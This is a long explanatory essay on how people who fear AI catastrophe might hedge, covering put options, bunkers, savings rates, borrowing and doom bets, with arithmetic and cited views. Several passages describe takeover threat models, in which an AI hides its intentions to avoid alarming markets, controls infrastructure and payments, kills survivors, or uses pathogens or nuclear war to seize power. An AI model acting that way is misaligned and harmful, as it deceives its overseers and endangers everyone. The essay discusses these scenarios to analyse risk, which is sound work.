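Cowen added in a follow-up post on Marginal Revolution that if the world ends suddenly, someone who bought puts out of their savings dies without having lived any worse for it. This helps his case a little, because Ben thinks there is nearly a one in five chance that nobody will ever use his savings. Giving up a dollar of them therefore costs him only about 80 cents, and his 2,500 falls to about 2,000. The point does not apply to anyone who would otherwise have spent the money or given it away.

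Anna should probably buy some puts, at least if she expects a very deep crash. Ben should not buy any in any of the table's cases. Cowen is more optimistic about the payout than Anna because he suspects that almost all the bad scenarios include a visible crisis. With the same credence in extinction and a usable crash in nine scenarios out of ten, he would need a return of only 51 times, or 20 times if ordinary crashes paid back their share. His advice follows from his expectation of a visible crisis, and the disagreement is over whether that expectation is right.

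### Would investors notice in time?

Cowen quotes a Twitter user who thinks AI systems will already control all the infrastructure by the time any humans start worrying about a takeover. He replies on Marginal Revolution that this user is a human who is already worried. He asks, as he did after the Berkeley debate, why nobody else should catch on as the evidence becomes public. He says that anyone who expects to be alone in seeing the danger claims a "remarkable oracle-like epistemic status" and grants it to hardly anyone else. He admits that this position is not strictly contradictory.

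Krishnan initially agrees with Cowen. He points out that people make money by being right before others are, which requires the others to agree eventually. In Strange Loop Canon, he asks why someone worried about AI would not at least keep renewing long-dated puts. By the end, he concedes that anyone who thinks humans could not tell the day before everyone dies from any other day has no bet to make. He also complains that nobody could ever show this belief to be false.

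Cowen's argument is a good reason to expect worry about AI to spread, but a put pays only if prices fall. Investors can think a technology is dangerous and still want to own shares in the companies that make it. Public concern about AI grew a great deal between 2023 and 2026, but over three years in that period the value of AI-linked companies rose by $27 trillion, equivalent to 36 per cent of the American stock market, according to an article quoted in NextDraft's *The Ante Establishment*.

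Even investors who became convinced that everyone would die within months would gain little by selling, because they would have hardly any time to spend the proceeds. For prices to collapse, an event such as an attack that cripples large companies or a government ban on their products has to frighten investors who expect to go on living. Some paths to extinction would probably include such an event, but a very capable AI that was hiding its intentions would have good reason to avoid one.

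### Timing, cost and collecting the money

People who worry about an AI catastrophe often object that they do not know when the crash will come. *You can't really bet on doom* describes someone who bets on a collapse between 2028 and 2030. Instead, growth in those years is unprecedented, the person loses the bet, and a rogue AI causes a collapse in 2032.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, put several such objections to Cowen. Cowen replied on Marginal Revolution that anyone who expects calamitous events within ten years, and sees the evidence accumulating, should buy some puts even without knowing the date. He added that they do not need contracts that last ten years.

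Long contracts could be worse than short ones. Suppose somebody buys a ten-year put with a strike price of 70 when the index is at 100. AI then drives the index to 300, and a crisis halves it to 150. The put pays nothing. Someone who had bought a new one-year put at the top, with a strike price of 210, would collect 60. Renewing every year lets the buyer raise the strike price as the market rises, which is especially important to people who expect a boom first.

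Not knowing the date makes protection more expensive. If Anna knew which three years contained her 10 per cent chance of a usable crash, she could buy puts only in those years, and they would have to return about 29 times their yearly cost instead of 95. Waiting for the first signs of trouble would not help, because puts become more expensive as soon as other people see the same signs.

Some investors look for a hedge that never expires, such as a fund linked to the VIX, an index of how much traders expect the S&P 500 to move over the next month. Nobody can buy the VIX itself, so these funds hold futures contracts on it. In calm periods, contracts that settle later usually cost more. The fund keeps selling contracts close to settlement and replacing them with more expensive ones, and it loses money each time. One of these funds, VIXM, lost about 90 per cent of its value in about five years.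 Even the panic of early 2020 only returned it to roughly its price three and a half years earlier. Such a fund is therefore a poor long-term holding for an investor who expects trouble at some point in the next decade. Puts also lose money in calm periods, but the buyer can decide each year how much to spend.

Krishnan suggests that a rich enough believer could ask a bank for a custom contract, which he calls a Perennial AI Doom Swap. The buyer would pay premiums for as long as necessary, and the bank would pay out when a specified catastrophe occurred. Krishnan thinks a bank would write something like this for a client with a few million dollars, though it would be complicated and expensive. The bank would also have to survive the catastrophe for the buyer to be paid.

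Buyers of ordinary exchange-traded puts do not depend on one seller. In the United States, the Options Clearing Corporation guarantees each trade and collects collateral from the sellers' brokers. The buyer still needs the exchange to be open and the payment system to work. The New York Stock Exchange closed for more than four months when the First World War broke out, and some people expect less warning than that before an AI catastrophe. An AI system that controlled the infrastructure could stop all payments. A careful owner would therefore sell early, while markets and payments still worked, and give up some of the gain, which makes Anna's 95-fold return harder to reach.

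Even if the puts paid, the money might not do much to prevent the disaster. If $10,000 of puts returned 50 times their cost, the $500,000 might fund a public campaign or help somebody's family move, but technical research on controlling AI takes years, and by then governments would presumably be spending billions. Organisations have a better reason to buy puts on AI shares. Many of the donors who fund AI safety work have fortunes that rise and fall with those shares, so a crash could cut safety groups' budgets just as the public started to listen to them. Puts would protect those budgets. A worried individual who thinks that donations reduce the risk might still do more good by giving away the $10,000 now.

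### Why many worriers own AI shares instead

People who expect AI to transform the economy before it kills anyone have an obvious reason to invest in AI. Yglesias, who had heard mostly bullish advice from such people, thinks only financial professionals need to consider whether the chance of extinction is 5 per cent or 85 per cent when they invest. He accuses the optimists of calling everyone with safety concerns a "doomer" and then wondering why these people do not act as if the world were doomed.

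Some worriers whom Yglesias knows recommend call options on index funds. A call, the opposite of a put, gives its owner the right to buy at a fixed price. Suppose a call costs $78 and lets its owner buy the S&P 500 at 10,000 until the end of 2029. If the index reached 20,000, the call would pay $10,000, or about 128 times its cost. A call's return has no ceiling, because shares can rise without limit. Someone who thinks a huge boom is much more likely than a usable crash would do better to buy calls than puts.

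The newsletter Model Thinking made a more formal case in November 2024, in an essay called "The end times portfolio is long". *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reproduces much of it. The essay imagines an investor who can buy a safe bond, an AI share and a non-AI share, and who decides how to divide their savings among them and how much to spend each year. A higher chance of doom makes the investor spend more now, but does not change how they divide whatever they still save. In the simplest model of this kind, with only one type of share, the best fraction of savings to hold in shares is

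(μ − r) ÷ (η × σ²)

where μ is the expected return on shares, r is the return on bonds, σ is the standard deviation of the share return and η measures how much the investor dislikes risk. If shares are expected to return 5 percentage points more than bonds, σ is 20 per cent and η is 2.5, the investor should keep half their savings in shares. The annual risk of extinction does not appear in the formula, because extinction makes shares and bonds equally worthless.

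The model assumes that the prospects for shares are the same every year, so extinction arrives without a crash beforehand. Cowen rejects that assumption, and the result depends on it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a crash in which shares lose 80 per cent of their value and investors still have time to use their money. With the other numbers unchanged, the investor should cut their shares from half of their savings to about a third. That is a large change, but it is far from a short position. Model Thinking is right that expecting the end times does not in itself call for a bet against the market. Cowen says on Marginal Revolution that worriers should "in some way or another be short the market", but the trade he proposes leaves most of their money in shares. The model does not include options, so it cannot show whether they should buy puts as well.

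AI shares can also protect their owner against a different disaster, losing a livelihood to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's specification and preface and had AI agents write the rest. In the main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes a quarter less. Given how much Chen assumes households dislike risk, a dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to them as before. Dividends on AI shares jump at the same time, so households will pay extra for those shares in advance. With a 1 per cent chance of such an advance in each period, AI shares cost roughly twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares do.

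Chen then adds a chance that the advance kills everyone. The higher that chance is, the smaller the premium on AI shares, because they are a useful hedge only if the household is alive to receive the dividends. So someone worried about AI who holds AI shares as insurance is insuring against unemployment, and the fear of extinction makes that insurance slightly less valuable. According to the preface, a later result about when households would want to block AI is wrong as written, but the result about the premium does not rely on it.

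People who plan to give their money away have another possible reason not to short AI shares. *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* describes investing so as to have more money in the worlds where it matters more. For example, someone who works to prevent climate change could buy shares in oil companies, and would then have more to give if those companies thrived and the climate got worse. It cites a proof by the economist Brigitte Roth Tran that, under fairly weak assumptions, philanthropists should invest more in such "evil" companies than they would if they only wanted profit. By the same logic, a donor who fears AI could buy AI shares, which would do well if AI advanced quickly and the danger grew.

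A companion essay, *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*, found that under most of the assumptions it tested, donors would do better with a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money than with a mission hedge. The AI boom is a stronger reason to own AI shares than the needs of the cause.

Someone worried about AI can own both shares and puts. In the LessWrong discussion *How to make money off of AGI ethically*, a person with experience of trading volatility argues that investment choices matter mainly if AI takes off slowly. For that case, the trader recommends growth shares, AI shares and a long volatility position, which gains when prices start to swing widely. Apart from the emphasis on AI, this is close to Cowen's advice.

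Cowen writes on Marginal Revolution that "it is your shorts, whether explicit or implicit, that reveal your true soul". He does not accept long positions as evidence of what someone believes, and calls them "easy bets", because their owner can be totally wrong about AI and still earn a normal return for the risk. Krishnan makes a similar complaint about people who answer the challenge by saying that they bought Nvidia. He says they have bet that AI will be important, but not that it will be deadly.

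That is fair to people who own a broad index fund, but less fair to people who buy calls with strike prices far above the market price, since they lose everything they paid if the boom does not come. Neither group has bet on extinction, and neither have people who buy puts. A put is a bet on a crash that leaves its owner time to spend the money, and someone can turn it down because they doubt that such a crash will happen.

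### Which beliefs call for puts

On the earlier numbers, if a put returns 50 times its yearly cost in an AI crash and ordinary crashes pay back 60 cents of every dollar spent on it, it breaks even when the chance of a usable AI crash is roughly 0.8 per cent a year, or 7.7 per cent over ten years. For someone with a credence of 20 per cent in extinction over that time, about two in five of the extinction scenarios would have to include such a crash. For someone with a credence of 5 per cent, the risk of extinction would not justify buying the put even if all of the scenarios included one. AI disasters that leave survivors also count towards the 7.7 per cent, so a person who thinks those are likely may want puts whatever they think about extinction.

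Bloom heard a professor put the chance of extinction at 99 per cent. That professor would need a usable crash in only about one scenario in thirteen to justify buying puts. To turn them down on these grounds, he would have to be confident both that everyone will die and that almost nothing will frighten investors first. Chivers, who expects a boom and sees only a smaller risk of extinction, has much less reason to buy them.

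Cowen's challenge is hardest to answer for people who publicly predict that AI will cause a devastating cyberattack or a pandemic within a few years, and who keep all their savings in shares. They expect a disaster that many people would survive and in which money would still be useful, so they cannot argue that nobody would be left to collect on a put option. They might still reasonably think that share prices would hold up, or that the puts cost too much.

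## Bunkers: which catastrophes a shelter could survive

In October 2023 a journalist asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether he was worried enough about AI to have prepared a bunker. Altman said he had "structures" but wouldn't call them a bunker. According to Business Insider, he then said, "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) The same year, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, reportedly told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI."

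Altman was talking about an AI that turns on people, and Sutskever about people fighting over the technology, so someone could consistently agree with both. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, take Sutskever's remark from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. He reportedly thought the scientists who built such a powerful technology would need protection because governments would covet it.

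Altman talked about bunkers again in July 2025, when he told the comedian Theo Von that he had underground basements with heavy concrete reinforcement. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid 'people dropping bombs again'*, he was thinking of building a proper bunker because "people are dropping bombs in the world again", not because of AI.

A shelter can be useful when markets have closed and a put option would pay nothing. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, describes a refuge (a shelter intended to preserve humanity) as a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they can then help civilisation recover when the people outside could not. He calls disasters that would kill everyone in the refuge "overkill", and disasters too mild for the refuge to matter "underkill".

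A private shelter helps its owner if it protects them from something that would have killed them outside, even if that thing doesn't threaten humanity as a whole. A storm cellar, for example, can save a family from a hurricane. Discouraging research on refuges for civilisation can therefore understate the value of a shelter for one household.

### A superintelligence that can look for survivors

Beckstead puts runaway AI in the overkill group, along with alien invasion, because a powerful hostile force could easily destroy any survivors. *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that an AI would look for survivors because they might build a rival AI. That reason would apply especially to engineers in a well-stocked bunker.

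An AI could also kill people in shelters without looking for them. AISafety.info, in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, describes an AI whose industry keeps doubling until factories and data centres cover the Earth and their waste heat makes the surface unlivable. To survive that, a shelter would have to supply air, food and cooling forever, on a planet the AI might eventually take apart for materials.

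Some people who worry about AI doubt that it would kill everyone. In the LessWrong discussion *Is it time to talk about AI doomsday prepping yet?*, one commenter argues that killing the last few people might not be worth the effort for an AI. The commenter thinks bunkers would probably fail, but that people living with stone tools in a remote forest with no valuable minerals might last for some time. A concrete shelter with its own power supply would be easier to notice than a hut. Another commenter says that in most AI outcomes either everyone lives or everyone dies, which would make prepping pointless.

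Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* offers a guess that if misaligned AIs took over, the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent, and about half of all people would die on average. Keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a very slight wish to do so might be enough. A reader replied that the chance of an AI caring even a little was at most 10 to 15 per cent. On either view, survival after a completed takeover would depend mainly on what the AI wanted, which a bunker would not change.

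A shelter is more likely to protect people before an AI has completed a takeover. Redwood Research considers deaths from failed takeover attempts and from AIs that kill many people because it helps them seize power. AISafety.info expects a completed takeover to kill everyone, but says people could survive if somebody stopped the AI partway through. An AI still trying to take over might use a pathogen or start a nuclear war, and researchers have studied shelters against both.

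### An engineered pandemic

To protect people from a pathogen, a shelter needs clean air and must be sealed before anyone infected enters, which is the harder requirement to meet. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, points out that someone who feels well could carry in a microbe with a long incubation period. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed refuges that ticket holders would enter in an emergency, partly to measure how worried people were. Jebari objects that such a refuge could be infected on its first day.

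Jebari proposes instead a refuge that always has people in it. About 150 residents would serve for a year or so, and their replacements would spend several weeks in quarantine before entering. The refuge would be secret, its residents could seal it from inside, and it would have a small nuclear reactor, indoor farms and provisions for decades. Jebari suggests that a signal such as a dramatic fall in global share prices could lock the doors temporarily. Neither this trigger nor Cowen's put options would work if the catastrophe came without warning.

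No household can live like this, but cheaper measures might give people more time. Wiblin and Snyder-Beattie (2025) describe turning ordinary homes into improvised clean rooms. A furnace fan or leaf blower pushes air through filters made from materials such as household insulation. This keeps the pressure higher inside than outside, so air leaks out through the cracks rather than in. Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin said that Snyder-Beattie's team thinks its whole plan, which includes protected buildings, could at least halve the risk of extinction from the worst biological catastrophes.

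The worst case discussed is mirror bacteria. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, so human immune systems might fail to recognise them. If such bacteria spread through soil and water, people might need protected rooms for years and a safe way to grow food.

Moving to an island is another hedge, and critics who look for bunkers would not notice it. In *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, Boyd and Wilson scored island nations from 0 to 1 as refuges from a catastrophic pandemic. Australia came first with 0.71, followed by New Zealand with 0.64 and Iceland with 0.58. When Boyd and Wilson summarised a related study online, one reader who was deciding between staying in Britain and taking a job in New Zealand called the post timely.

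### Nuclear war

A nuclear shelter has to keep out radiation from fallout and, if it is near a target, withstand the blast. The radiation falls to about a hundredth of its first-hour level within two days, so a few weeks of food and water would cover the most dangerous time and could save many people. Beckstead cites a 1979 US government report estimating that an all-out war with Russia would kill between 35 and 77 per cent of Americans within 30 days. The owner has to be close to the shelter, though, because missiles might arrive before even government officials could reach their bunkers.

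Food would be a problem for longer. Smoke from burning cities can rise above the rain clouds, and *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that it can stay there for several years, blocking sunlight and cooling the surface. Beckstead found that government and private shelters generally held no more than about a year of food, and Switzerland's communal bunkers held four and a half months. A longer supply need not be expensive, since about a tonne of dry grain has enough calories for one person for five years, though it isn't a complete diet.

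Boyd and Wilson also looked for islands that could get through such a winter, and The Jerusalem Post lists New Zealand, Australia, the Solomon Islands, Iceland and Vanuatu as the most promising. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on where people could best withstand nuclear war, pandemics, huge volcanic eruptions, attacks on electricity grids and several other disasters. It finds no place resilient to all of them. Australia did well against the widest range but would still need continued trade. The comparison did not include hostile AI.

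If an AI had started the war, surviving the winter might not be enough. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion points out that the AI would probably still be there afterwards.

### Social breakdown

An AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down power grids, or a struggle between governments over AI, could leave most people alive but short of food, fuel and police. A shelter would then need supplies for weeks or months, and a way to keep other people out. Jebari recommends a secret site far from cities, because hostile groups are more likely to form in cities. Sutskever's bunker would have had to resist governments, which is much harder than resisting looters.

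Beckstead doubts that refuges would do much for humanity after a collapse, since the survivors outside would hold far more food, tools and skills than the people inside. But a private owner would care less about the world's total supplies than about having enough to eat that winter, and a hidden store helps with that as long as it stays hidden. Individuals cannot buy some other forms of protection. Jehn and colleagues found that places cope better with disasters when they have good government, low inequality and people who trust one another.

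### What a $50,000 shelter would have to do

Suppose a shelter costs $50,000 and its owner thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI catastrophe will happen while the shelter is usable. To decide whether it is worth the money, the owner needs to put a price on a small reduction in the risk of death. US government agencies do this with the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates every year, gives $14.2 million as the value for 2025.

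If s is the share of AI catastrophes in which the shelter would save an owner who would otherwise have died, it breaks even when

0.2 × s × $14,200,000 = $50,000

which makes s about 1.8 per cent. For the shelter to be a bad buy on these numbers, it would have to make no difference in more than 98 per cent of AI catastrophes. Someone who says that a bunker is pointless because everyone would die therefore needs almost all of the risk to be total. Otherwise they need a second reason, such as that the shelter would fail or that they would survive without it.

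Redwood Research's guesses imply about a 26 per cent chance that a given person would die in a takeover that other people survived. If those takeovers were the only AI catastrophes, the shelter would have to prevent about one in fifteen of those deaths. It might not be able to if most of the deaths came from the AI's later decisions, but it could if most came from a pandemic during the takeover.

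The calculation favors buying a shelter. It assumes that life after the catastrophe would be as good and as long as life before it. Someone who expected to come out to hunger, danger and the loss of nearly everyone they knew might value that life a quarter as much, or not want it at all. The calculation also bases the value of safety on small trade-offs, such as accepting a riskier job for slightly higher pay. A person who would spend $142 on safety may have no way to find $50,000, and a tenant has nowhere to build a shelter. The table shows how the break-even share changes.

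| Change to the example | Share of AI catastrophes in which the shelter must save the owner |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 1.8% |
| It also saves three relatives, whose lives the owner values equally | 0.4% |
| The owner would pay only half as much for safety | 3.5% |
| Life afterwards is worth a quarter as much | 7% |
| The owner's credence is 0.05 | 7% |
| The owner would pay half as much, life is worth a quarter as much, and the credence is 0.05 | 56% |

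A moderately worried person who has an average income and expects life after a catastrophe to be bleak can reasonably do without a bunker, even if many AI catastrophes would leave survivors. Not having one is harder to justify for a rich person who puts the risk at 20 per cent or more and expects a decent life afterwards.

A better shelter would not always justify its price either. Jebari compares his refuge to a nuclear submarine that cost $2 billion. Divided among 150 residents, that is about $13 million each. For someone whose credence in an AI catastrophe is 0.2, a place that would save them in every such catastrophe would be worth only $2.8 million. The argument for building such refuges depends on the future generations who might descend from the residents.

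The same $50,000 might also do more good if the owner spent it on preventing the catastrophe. This objection fails for someone who cares only about their own survival, because a donation that size would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about a third of a percentage point to match a break-even shelter. For someone who cares equally about everyone alive, the objection is overwhelming, because cutting the chance of human extinction by one in two trillion would save more lives on average than that shelter. Many of the people Cowen challenges are effective altruists, who can give this answer if they donate the money, but not if they spend it on themselves.

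Failing to take small precautions is harder to excuse than not having a bunker. For someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, spending $500 on stored food and a good respirator would be worthwhile if it saved their life in about one such catastrophe out of 5,700. A critic would learn more by asking people who worry about AI whether they have taken these precautions than by asking about bunkers.

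### What owning a bunker shows

People also buy bunkers to survive other disasters, so owning one doesn't prove that someone expects AI to kill everyone. Business Insider reports that Rising S, a luxury bunker builder, had sold 232 of its high-end models by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and that 200 of those sales came in the previous five years. The writer Douglas Rushkoff, who has studied how rich people prepare for disaster, says they fear environmental collapse, unrest, nuclear explosions, solar storms, viruses and computer attacks. Altman, who has publicly warned of extinction from AI, said he wanted a better shelter because of bombs.

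Sutskever's plan is better evidence of worry about AI, because he tied the bunker to the release of AGI. But it does not show that he expected extinction, because someone who was sure that AGI would kill everyone, even people in bunkers, would have had no reason to build one.

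## Saving, borrowing and interest rates: what expecting extinction does predict

A put option or a bunker costs money now and pays off later, so neither is any use to someone who expects to die without warning. But a person who thinks money may soon be worthless has a reason to spend it while it still buys things, by saving less or by borrowing. The reply that nobody will remain to benefit may therefore justify not hedging, but it is also a reason not to pay into an ordinary pension. When Bloom met the professor who gave humanity about ten years, he asked whether the man was saving for retirement, which was a better question than why he owned no puts.

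### How annual risk adds to the discount rate

Annual risk, written m below, is the chance that extinction comes in a given year if it has not come before. A dollar due in a year's time is useful with probability 1 − m, and a dollar due in ten years with probability (1 − m)^10. If someone has a credence of 0.2 in extinction within ten years, and thinks the risk is the same every year, then

(1 − m)^10 = 0.8

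which makes m about 2.2 per cent. With a credence of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1 and m is about 20.6 per cent.

People discount later payments even when they are sure of surviving, because they are impatient and because they expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less. Suppose someone spends $1 less today and lends it for a year at an interest rate r, after inflation. They will get back 1 + r dollars, but will be alive to use them only with probability 1 − m. They are content with the loan, and want to lend neither more nor less, when

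(1 − m) × (1 + r) ÷ [(1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^η] = 1

As long as the numbers are small, this is close to

r = ρ + m + ηg

In both formulas, ρ is impatience, the extra return per year that a person wants for waiting. g is the yearly growth they expect in their spending, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls for them as they spend more. If their spending doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when η is 1, and a quarter as much when η is 2.

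Economists call this the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, who also inferred credences from bets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use a version in which ρ includes the chance of death. Keeping the chance of death separate from ρ makes it easier to see what a fear of extinction adds.

Someone with ρ at 1 per cent, g at 2 per cent and η at 1 will lend at about 3 per cent if there is no risk of extinction. They will want about 5.3 per cent if their credence in extinction within ten years is 0.2, and nearly 30 per cent if it is 0.9. (For the last case, the short formula gives only 23.6 per cent, because it becomes inaccurate when the risk is large.) No safe investment pays close to 30 per cent, so a person with a credence of 0.9 should prefer to spend.

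### A savings plan at different credences

To see how much less a worried person should save, imagine Clara, who is 35 and takes home $100,000 a year. She has no savings yet and expects no other pension. She plans to work for 32 more years and, if AI does not kill her, to live for 20 years after that. Her savings earn 3 per cent after inflation, and her impatience is also 3 per cent, so without the risk of extinction she would spend the same amount every year. Her η is 2, and she cannot borrow. She believes the danger will be over if humanity survives the next ten years.

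| Clara's credence in extinction within ten years | Annual risk | Share of first year's pay she should save | What she can spend each year after the decade, if humanity survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 22% | $77,900 |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 20% | $77,500 |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 15% | $76,300 |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | nothing | $72,700 |
| 0.9 | 20.6% | nothing | $68,900 |
| 0.99 | 36.9% | nothing | $67,900 |

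At a credence of 0.2, Clara should still save, though about a third less than she otherwise would. Savings rates vary so much between people that nobody could tell from her bank statements whether she was worried about AI or just liked to spend more. At 0.9 she should save nothing for seven years, and at 0.99 nothing for nine. If she told a festival audience that extinction was 99 per cent likely within ten years and then put a fifth of her pay into a pension, her conduct would fit a credence of about 0.05 much better than the one she stated. Whether pension contributions are consistent with a person's forecast therefore depends on its probability and date, and a critic has to ask for both before drawing any conclusion.

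The last column shows that Clara would lose surprisingly little if she stopped saving and turned out to be wrong. If she puts extinction at 99 per cent and saves nothing for nine years, she still has 22 years of earnings left when the decade ends, and she lives on about 13 per cent less than if she had never worried. This weakens the case for explaining the professor's saving, if he did save, as a precaution in case he was wrong. A man of 60 who stopped saving would have far less time to recover, so he would have a better excuse for continuing to save.

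These results assume that the danger passes. If Clara thought the annual risk would stay at 2.2 per cent for the rest of her life, she should save only about 5 per cent of her first year's pay, because her chance of reaching retirement would be less than half. So two people who agree on a 20 per cent chance of extinction within ten years could have good reason to save very different amounts if they disagree about the risk after that.

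### What some worriers say about their pensions

Nate Soares puts nothing into his 401(k), the usual American workplace pension. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of extinction for many years. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he told Matteo Wong for *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (The Atlantic, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason in the same article. He expects everything to be fully automated by the time he could draw on a retirement fund, "if we're around".

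According to the table, Soares's choice is the right one for someone who assigns a high probability to extinction soon. It also leaves him worse off if he is wrong, which is what critics ask for. Cowen could not fairly accuse Soares of talking about doom while living as if it were not coming.

Hendrycks's answer is harder to interpret because it contains two reasons to save less. In the Ramsey rule, fear of extinction raises m, and hope of a rich automated economy raises g. An engineer who thinks that AI will make everyone wealthy by 2040, and that nobody will need a pension, might have no retirement savings, just like Soares. So even when someone who worries about AI saves nothing, that doesn't show which of the two futures they expect.

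These two interviews don't show what most people who worry about AI do. Some who do contribute to a 401(k) may simply be taking free money, since many American employers add to what their staff put in. If an employer adds 50 cents to each dollar and lets staff keep it at once, a worker who puts in $1,000, leaves the job a year later and pays the 10 per cent early-withdrawal penalty has $1,350 before tax. Turning that down makes sense only for someone who expects extinction within months or badly needs the cash.

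### Planning for the worlds in which people survive

Other worriers plan as if humanity will survive. The physicist Richard Feynman later regretted not having thought this way. Soon after helping to build the atomic bomb, he sat in a New York restaurant and worked out how far the damage from a bomb like Hiroshima's would reach. When he saw people building bridges or roads, he thought they were crazy to make things that would soon be destroyed. Decades later the bridges were still standing, and he said he was glad that other people had had the sense to build them.

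Zvi Mowshowitz gives similar advice, although he expects that very capable AI would probably kill everyone. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, he tells readers to keep saving most of what they would have saved anyway. He prefers to call this building up assets, because money could be very useful in a strange future as well as in a normal one. American savers who suddenly need their retirement money can usually get it in about a week, for a 10 per cent penalty plus tax. He also recommends having children, and warns that living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for about a month but not for years.

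This advice is partly consistent with the arithmetic. To save as if there were no risk, a person with a credence of 0.2 in extinction would need to think that a dollar will be worth 1.25 times as much if people survive as it would be in an ordinary future. That seems easy to believe if having capital might decide who does well after AI takes over most jobs. With a credence of 0.9, the dollar would have to be worth ten times as much, which is much stranger to believe, because AI would presumably have made most goods cheap.

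Mowshowitz also argues that being unprepared for a normal future causes stress, worries the people who love you and makes it harder to admit a mistake. This argument for saving does not depend on surviving. Someone with savings feels secure this year, and the annual risk of extinction does not reduce that benefit. A person could reasonably pay a good deal for that security, though it would be odd to pay a fifth of one's income for it while expecting to die within the decade.

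He also concedes part of the critics' case. He says many people who hear the arguments about AI keep the information separate from the rest of their thinking and live as if the risk did not exist, so their belief does not guide their actions. He thinks this forgoes some benefit but is far safer than overreacting, and he warns readers not to give up their normal prospects just to satisfy critics who ask why they haven't already done so.

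Planning for survival is much easier to defend as a way to choose investments than as a way to decide how much to save. Money saved for 2040 is useful only if people are alive then, so its owner should choose investments that suit the worlds where people survive, however likely extinction is. An employee with shares in an AI company might think that humanity will survive only if governments stop the most advanced projects, which would ruin the company. That employee should sell the shares, even if they expect the price to soar in the worlds where everybody dies. An employee who expects survival to come with a huge AI boom should keep them.

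### Why not borrow?

Whether the risk of dying soon makes borrowing worthwhile depends on how likely a person thinks early death is and on the interest rate. On the figures used for the Ramsey rule, someone with a credence of 0.2 should turn down any loan with an interest rate above about 5.3 per cent after inflation, which rules out most unsecured borrowing. With a credence of 0.9, they would gain even from credit card debt at 20 per cent, at least for the first few thousand dollars. Each further dollar of debt is worth less to them because they already have more to spend now and will have less to live on later.

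Mowshowitz advises against all debt except a mortgage. He argues mainly that borrowing adds little to what people can spend if they intend to repay, because they have to start preparing well before the loan is due. Even someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone usually does not know the year. Suppose that in 2027 a man is sure extinction will come by 2050 and thinks every year until then equally likely. By his own estimate, he has a 57 per cent chance of being alive in 2037 to repay a ten-year loan. The absence of large debts is therefore weaker evidence about a person's beliefs than critics sometimes suppose, unless that person has named a date before the loan is due.

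### Bets that pay the pessimist first

Someone who bets on extinction can't collect after winning, but the bet can still work if the optimist pays at the start. In the best-known bet of this kind, made in January 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation since 2017, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under their terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth, so Yudkowsky would owe the money even after a catastrophe that left survivors there. The bet is still open, and inflation has already raised the amount he would owe to more than $265.

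For Yudkowsky this amounts to a thirteen-year loan that he has to repay only if humanity survives. Doubling in thirteen years is a real interest rate of about 5.5 per cent, since 1.055 multiplied by itself thirteen times is roughly 2. Suppose that his money would otherwise earn 2 per cent after inflation, so that $100 in 2017 is worth the same to him as $129 in 2030. If p is his credence in extinction before the deadline, the bet breaks even when

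(1 − p) × $200 = $129

which makes p about 0.35. If he took the bet purely for gain, he must have thought extinction by 2030 more likely than that. The threshold moves a lot with the return he could get elsewhere. It is 50 per cent if his money would earn nothing, and close to zero if it would earn 5.5 per cent.

But Yudkowsky didn't take the bet purely for gain. He said at the time that it did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the date, and he joked about exploiting Caplan's long record of winning public bets by having him bet on the world's survival. The bet therefore doesn't show that Yudkowsky's credence was 0.35.

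Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, raises a more general problem. The $100 benefits the pessimist only if they spend it before the world ends, but spending it gives the optimist good reason to doubt that the debt will be paid. If the pessimist instead sets the money aside, along with enough of their own to cover the repayment, they have locked up $200 until the world ends or the bet falls due. Lermen concludes that neither side has a coherent incentive to make the bet.

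One reply is to give the pessimist an extra year to pay after the bet resolves. They could then spend everything beforehand and, if they were still alive, earn the money back. Lermen asked how that differs from moving the date of the bet, and was told that the bet still resolves on the original date but the loser has a year to earn the money. The pessimist would no longer have to keep capital locked up, but the optimist would still have to trust them to pay, and anyone who expects AI to replace most workers might doubt that the money would be easy to earn in that year.

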